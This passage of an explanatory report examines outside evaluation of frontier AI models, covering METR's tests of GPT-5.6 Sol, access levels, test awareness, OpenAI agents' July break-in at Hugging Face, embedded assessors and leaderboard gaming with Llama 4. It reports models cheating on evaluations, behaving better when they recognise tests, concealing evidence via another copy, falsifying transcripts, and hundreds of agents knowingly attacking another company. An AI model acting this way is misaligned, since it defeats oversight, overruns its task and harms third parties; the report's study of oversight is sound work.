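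METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A reader who saw only the first, 11.3 hours, would think Sol unremarkable, because Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. It would also fit METR's earlier forecast, which allowed for 13 hours 25 minutes by April. The other two figures are far above the 20 hours that METR had considered safe.

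METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This is a sensible way to judge whether a figure of 270 hours is plausible. But METR's most direct test had not settled the question, and some of the evidence METR used to settle it came from OpenAI, whose model it was judging.

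### Which doubts more access would remove

More access would help METR decide which attempts were cheating. In tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor flagged 27 attempts, and METR's staff confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95 per cent of known cheating by other models. METR already had Sol's reasoning traces, so access to Sol's internal activity would help mainly with cheating that leaves no sign in those traces.

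METR could also learn more about what Sol can do without cheating. It believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so with more time it could change the wording, fix the bugs that Sol exploited and rerun the tests. If OpenAI allowed it, METR could try training Sol further to stop it cheating, though this might change Sol's abilities too.

Evaluators have to decide how to count cheating, however much access they have. When a model cheats by finding hidden source code, an employer who wants software written to a specification has good reason to call that a failure. But finding the code takes skill, and someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions would want to count that skill.

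METR also has too few long tasks. The set it used for Sol contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When a model completes most of the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on those 31. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the most informative ones. White-box access to Sol would not add any long tasks. METR would have to write more and measure how long people need for them, and a 40-hour task takes a programmer a full working week.

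Even a precise time horizon would not show how well the model does outside the test. METR has found that models can complete hour-long programming tasks and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A developer's records of how its own staff use a model would be better evidence, and evaluators embedded in the company might be able to see them.

### What each level of access adds

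Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning traces, several checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters that can be switched off | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions and tools, its safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
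| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, the probability of each word, the filters' responses | Settings used in the product, detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Internal activity, training towards any objective the evaluator chooses, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests, design of the scaffold | More than 20 |

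Limited access often leads to false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability and the test misses it. One common cause is refusals, which AL1 addresses by giving evaluators a version of the model without them. With such a version, SecureBio could have learned more from the practical tasks that GPT-5.5 refused. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, its standing instructions, which evaluators also see at AL1, may show that the developer told it not to.

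An evaluator at AL1 still has to judge the model from a sample of its answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, but if people asked the same question a million times, the model would give that answer about 100 times. At AL2 the evaluator can see the probability of each word, and so can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers that the evaluator can specify in advance. The model could word a long plan in countless ways, so training it further on relevant examples is a better way to bring out a hidden ability.

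At AL3 an evaluator can look for abilities and intentions that never appear in the model's answers. She can test whether the model's internal activity differs when it lies, or alter that activity and see what the model does. Researchers have used such methods on open-weight models to find harmful behaviour that ordinary questions missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model, so the claim that they would help there is largely a prediction.

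The tests of OpenAI's models included much of the model access in AL1 but lasted less than the minimum of 20 working days. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 working days, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about ten. The minimum comes from the European Union's Code of Practice, which also calls for "appropriate" access.

Charnock and colleagues find that giving evaluators more in one respect only partly makes up for limiting them in another. Word probabilities let an evaluator reach a precise result with fewer questions, which saves time. But a long file on the training data is of little use to an evaluator with three days to read it, and no file will reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

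A company that gives evaluators an extra month before a fixed release date has to give them an earlier version of the model, which may differ more from the final one. The evaluators can build and debug their tests on the early version and then repeat the most important ones on the final model, but only if the company leaves a few days for this. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's late warning about the bug used up much of that time.

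### When the model recognises the test

Even a long test can mislead if the model detects it and behaves better as a result. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), outputs alone can't support a claim that people will keep control of a model, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and differently once people use it.

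Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of being tested in 22.1 per cent of samples, up from 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 per cent, to see whether it would fail on purpose. It scored 99.6 per cent, but it showed awareness of being tested in 52 per cent of those samples, and in some it named the kind of test. It may therefore have done its best because it recognised the test, rather than out of honesty.

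Apollo Research also worked with OpenAI to test whether this awareness changes behaviour. They edited the reasoning of an earlier model, o3, and measured how often it acted covertly, for example by concealing important information. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Evaluators with ordinary access can't run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

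Reading the reasoning also misses any awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of this awareness in 0.8 per cent of cases, but signs in the model's internal activity in 6.5 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It asks for access to internal activity and, more generally, to anything a company's own testers have used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

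Apollo's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one it argues for. Awareness of the test roughly halved o3's covert actions, but they still occurred in 13 per cent of cases, often enough for a tester to notice from the outputs. Outputs are therefore better evidence of deception than of honesty, and a company that wants to release a model usually needs evidence of honesty.

Apollo also says that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and always affects the results. A rate of 6.5 per cent doesn't prove that, although the assumption is prudent if a single failure could be catastrophic. Evidence from a model's internal activity also needs checking, because a pattern that researchers label "test awareness" may partly represent something else, and suppressing it may change the model in other ways. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since deeper access would help its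 work.

OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR says that the usual pre-release testing can't establish whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

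### Leaks, staff time and the right to publish

Deeper access also gives evaluators more information and capabilities to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees the probability of each word can work out details of a model's size and design, and that access to the model's internal activity might help an attacker reconstruct some of its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry technical knowledge from one to another without meaning to. The experts whom Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted raised similar fears of theft and copying.

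Giving evaluators access also takes up the developer's staff time. Engineers have to set up special versions of the model, protect them and answer the evaluators' questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A longer test may delay the release.

To address most of the security risks, Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Evaluators would either send their analyses there and get back only the results, or work in the company's offices. Apollo similarly suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive tests. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, could protect both the model and the evaluator's questions, but existing ones need all parties to be online at the same time. Other privacy tools are still too inefficient to use reliably on a large scale.

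Contracts and ordinary office security can provide some protection. Companies can screen evaluators, require them to sign confidentiality agreements, give them accounts that expire, and log everything they do. These measures protect better against carelessness than against a determined spy. Common standards and a single contact person would save staff time, although setting up all of these arrangements would use some of it.

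Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. This is plausible, because companies have already let outsiders train some models further or see word probabilities. There is more reason for caution about AL3, because nobody had tried its arrangements on a closed frontier model.

A company can also show evaluators its evidence instead of giving them more access to the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat this, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results over several weeks (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). OpenAI changed the training after their comments. Such a review can uncover a bad method, but the reviewers depend on the company for the data.

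Confidentiality agreements protect the company's secrets, but they also give it power over what the public learns. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require outside testers to get its written approval before they publish, and define everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside testers and says payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment but accepts free access and computing credit, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

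OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. A reader who sees only approved reports can't know whether a company has ever blocked one. METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation of Sol as robust formal oversight.

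## Models that never leave the company, and evaluators who go inside

Before a release, OpenAI arranges outside tests of models it expects to sell. Developers also have models that they use only in-house, keep for research or decide not to launch, and testing tied to releases will usually miss these.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. In early October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't give the model problems of their own or see how often it failed.

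If developers hold back their strongest models and those that fail safety tests, the released models will look both less capable and safer than the full set. An evaluator with full access to every public model could therefore underestimate both what AI can do and how badly it can behave.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it.

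Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which they call the "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM). OpenAI told them it had never intended HPIM for production. The other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, although OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test. An evaluator who had tested every model on the market would therefore have tested the model behind about one attacker in twenty.

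OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, that flaw can't be exploited, and agents with these impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

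In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway because it might help the other agents on the board. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack took part. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they joined, but the investigators had agreed not to pursue the question.

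Sol, the public model, may have joined the attack less readily than HPIM. Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (10 per cent) that OpenAI found by searching for users of the board, but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. If the two figures are comparable, about three in ten Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with six in ten for HPIM. This comparison is only suggestive, because the 5 per cent is a rounded estimate and the two groups may have had different opportunities to join. If the difference is real, tests of Sol could have revealed this kind of behaviour but understated how common it was in the unreleased model.

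### Six days of access after the fact

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way will come mostly from attackers, so they can't show what share of the agents stayed out of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke at some length with nine researchers.

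To check whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts, the evaluators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they could read only a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

Both records came from OpenAI, and agents had planted false entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones, or that agents had deleted messages from the board.

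Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, containing errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Sol had taken part in the attack, and its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught them. The headline counts are more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking, because the investigators could check the counts in several ways.

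The investigators could not run experiments on HPIM, so they could not test whether it would repeat its behaviour or do something worse. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. In August, OpenAI revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigators had started work a week before that talk, as one of them writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

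METR had earlier called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's repairs would work. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators' 29 July agreement with OpenAI excluded both tracing the behaviour to training runs and judging the repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. Those details would help an outsider judge whether OpenAI's next model is likely to behave the same way.

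### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same with "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would stay for a long period and see internal models and records. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

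OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will mostly study alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. METR will examine a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

| Assessor | Task | Material | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
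| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and code, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
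| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, past transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons learned, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is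 unfavourable.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each person. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing and workspace. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish any results about it. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people will learn what Transluce finds in that model. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

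METR takes no payment either. ITPro's summary of the four agreements does not mention who pays Apollo or Goodfire. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

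Assessors under these arrangements see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but an employee who knows of a problem with no written record would still have trouble getting it into Apollo's report.

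METR had asked for more in October. It wanted outside researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

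OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and knew what such work requires, though he may have a grievance. Transluce, which has no such grievance, states that its own access is not "employee-like".

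By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that is the final scope, Apollo will struggle to answer its questions about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them.

Anthropic committed first, but there is no public sign yet that it has named assessors or agreed terms with any. In mid-November, Boise State Public Radio reported only that the company had said it would set up such a programme. OpenAI's terms are easier to criticise partly because OpenAI and its assessors have published some of them.

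### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator can see. The assurance levels also account for how much of the company she examines and how much she has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

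Auditors at AAL-3 would assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems and decision-making. At AAL-4, they would verify continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that auditors may also have to rule out deception by the models, which can falsify the records that an honest company hands over.

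Transluce's six-week pilot fits AAL-1. Apollo and METR will see training records and checkpoints, so their access is closer to AAL-2, but their scope is too narrow for that level. Neither will examine OpenAI's information security or check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

The Hugging Face investigation was also mostly AAL-1, since it covered one incident in six days with material that OpenAI supplied. The random check of 100 messages went further, because the investigators tested the company's evidence instead of accepting it.

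METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases and intends to repeat the exercise. This was closer in scope to AAL-2 than OpenAI's November agreements are, but METR still depended on the companies for much of its information, and they decided which non-public details it could publish.

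### When the company chooses the sample

Even with this access, outsiders may still see an unrepresentative sample. They used to see only the models that a company released, and now they also see the internal models, records and employees that it selects. Mother Jones argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine.

Suppose a company has done ten training runs, two of which produced serious misbehaviour. An assessor who picks three runs at random has a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of the bad ones. If the company knows which runs went wrong and picks the three itself, it can reduce that chance to zero.

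The objection is much weaker when an assessor finds something bad. Misbehaviour found in material that the company selected still happened, and a company trying to look good is unlikely to have chosen the material because it showed misbehaviour. OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data for the Hugging Face investigation, yet the report describes hundreds of the company's agents knowingly joining an attack. But if Apollo finds no subversion, it can clear only the models and periods it examined.

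How the run is chosen also matters. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run is a reasonable place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, though it isn't a random choice, and the company can't easily swap it for a more flattering one. Assessors can also compare one internal record with another, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps. None of this helps with a record that the assessors don't know exists.

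Companies give security as a reason for some of these limits, but technology can make that reason less persuasive. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in which a secure enclave at Google held Google's model weights and AVERI's encrypted test questions, and ran code that both sides had approved. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. But the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small one already on the market, and AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially and did not publish a safety score. The method can protect secrets, but a company still has to agree to use it on an unreleased model and let the public see the results.

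The incidents that become public are also a selected sample. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A similar episode confined to OpenAI's own computers might have stayed secret. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Wijk and colleagues investigated only the break-in.

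The hardest part of the problem is which companies let evaluators in, because better access to OpenAI tells evaluators nothing about a company that keeps outsiders away. METR's risk report covers only the developers that took part. Careful companies may be more willing to admit evaluators, and if so, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is. The White House accord, which OpenAI cites as one reason for its programme, could widen the sample, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it. But it is voluntary and includes no Chinese developer. Unless the law requires companies to admit auditors, evaluators can't assume that what they found at the companies that let them in is also true of the others.

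## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: when the tested version is not the released one

A company that gives assessors access to its models can choose which ones they see. It has a similar choice on a public leaderboard, because it supplies the model that strangers test. In April 2025, Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised an excellent score from Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential leaderboards, but the score was for a different version from the one people could download.

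### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer, as Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains. The platform's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each AI model has a strength π, and model i beats model j with probability

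P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The operator finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. A model three times as strong as its opponent wins 75 per cent of the time. The operator then converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 per cent of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent. The operator can compare two models through common opponents even if no one has voted on them head to head.

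### Second place and thirty-second place

In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417. That version ranked second but fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, according to The Decoder, so its style probably accounted for some of its success. LMArena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder (2025) warned against reading too much into ranks, since neighbouring models often had only marginally different scores.

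*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was "chat optimized". LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to update its rules, according to Willison (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

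### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that selective testing on the Arena went well beyond this one model. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the platform let some companies test several unreleased variants at once under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

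To count these variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025, along with models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. The small sample could have missed some variants, and attributing anonymous models to a company is uncertain. Still, Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its list of the paper's alleged errors. The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the number but refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.

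Singh and colleagues also estimated how much data each company got from the Arena, since developers can collect visitors' questions when their models take part. Google received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. The 41 models whose developers had published more than the weights shared 8.9 per cent. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of all contests, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for any model from the start-up Reka.

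Arena objected that the paper undercounted open models, which Arena put at 40.9 per cent. This is close to the paper's total of 38.6 per cent for the two open groups, so the dispute is largely about what counts as open. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer could test variants privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. But Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, and some of them, who work for the AI company Cohere, said they had learned of private testing only by asking. Cohere has an interest in the dispute because its models compete on Arena.

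### How much luck adds

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1200. Each measured score differs from 1200 by chance, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, any one variant has only a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring above 1220. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

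1 − 0.977^27,

or about 46 per cent. The average score of the best variant is 1200 + 10 × m, where m is the expected maximum of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws, m is almost exactly 2, so the best variant scores about 20 points too high. For two draws the excess is 5.6 points, for ten it is 15 and for 50 it is 22.

Ten points is a realistic standard deviation for an Arena score. When Cohere submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95 per cent error bar of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Arena is right that such a gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from that noise.

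How much companies gain in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but their paper reports inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only about five. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes would cut the 20 points in the example to ten.

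Retesting the winning variant removes the error if the company or the platform discards the old votes, because the variant is then as likely to score below 1200 as above it. Adding new votes to the old ones reduces the error more slowly. With equal numbers of each, half the error, or ten points, remains.

Arena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, even though the expected error in the example is already 15 points with ten models.

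### A better variant that nobody can download

A company may also pick a variant that is actually better. Arena argued that one purpose of a good benchmark is to help developers find their best model, and that only a real improvement can raise a score by much. Singh and colleagues had some evidence of real differences between variants. Two versions of another Cohere model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059. Given the published error bars, two equally good versions would show a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time.

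Now suppose the true scores of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of ten points around 1200. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the highest-scoring variant gets about 1228 on average. Half of its lead over 1200 is luck, so it would score about 1214 on a fresh test.

| What the company does | Published score | Fresh score of the winner | Score of the version people get |
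|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 27 equal variants and releases the winner | 1220 | 1200 | 1200 |
| Tests 27 unequal variants and releases the winner | 1228 | 1214 | 1214 |
| Tests 27 unequal variants and releases an average one | 1228 | 1214 | 1200 |

If people are using a different model from the one tested, more votes for the winner won't correct the mistake. Maverick fits this case best. Around Cohere's two versions on the leaderboard, 38 points covered ten places. At that spacing, a drop of 30 places would be more than 100 points, several times what luck would add to the score of the best of 27 versions. This comparison is crude, but Meta said that Maverick's tested and released versions differed.

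On Chatbot Arena, a better model is one that wins more votes. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on 500 Arena-style questions from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Arena replied that an AI model had judged the answers, so the experiment did not show how real visitors would vote. Even so, the extra training would not have helped a buyer who wanted a model for factual questions.

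### Different models under the same name

Anyone could download the released Maverick, but running large models takes expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. A host can save money by quantising the model, which stores each weight with fewer digits and slightly changes the answers. It can also send some questions to a cheaper model. In either case, the customer sees only text under the original model's name.

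Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The auditor runs the original weights, collects several answers to each of about 25 prompts, and collects the same number from the host. She then counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token or character. Suppose two answers from the original match in 12 positions on average, as do two from the host, but an answer from each matches in only nine. The distance between the two sources is

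12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If the host served the original model, mixed pairs would also match in about 12 positions and the distance would be near zero. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "original" and "host" and recalculates the distance each time to see whether chance could explain a distance of 6.

The test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4 per cent of the time with an average of ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (services that each offer one model from one host) for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would, although a difference does not by itself mean worse answers.

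A host can avoid detection fairly easily. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test rarely detected quantisation in smaller models. With larger models, it did no better than chance when the host used the quantised version for only 20 per cent of answers. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Other checks based on text did worse. Classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when they compared a model with its quantised version. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family and developer, and a host can instruct it to give a different answer. Benchmark scores are too coarse to detect quantisation reliably. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, and its quantised version scored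 77.8 per cent. CAISI's rerun of a science benchmark on its own copy of DeepSeek was useful for finding set-up errors, but a similar check of somebody else's service could easily miss quantisation.

### Honest hosts also differ

An auditor can also accuse an honest host by mistake. Hosts choose different temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words), add their own standing instructions or discourage repetition, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such choices. The auditor runs the advertised model on her own computer and scores each answer she received, with a higher score the less likely that model was to produce it. An unusual temperature shifts all the scores in the same direction, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose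 scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

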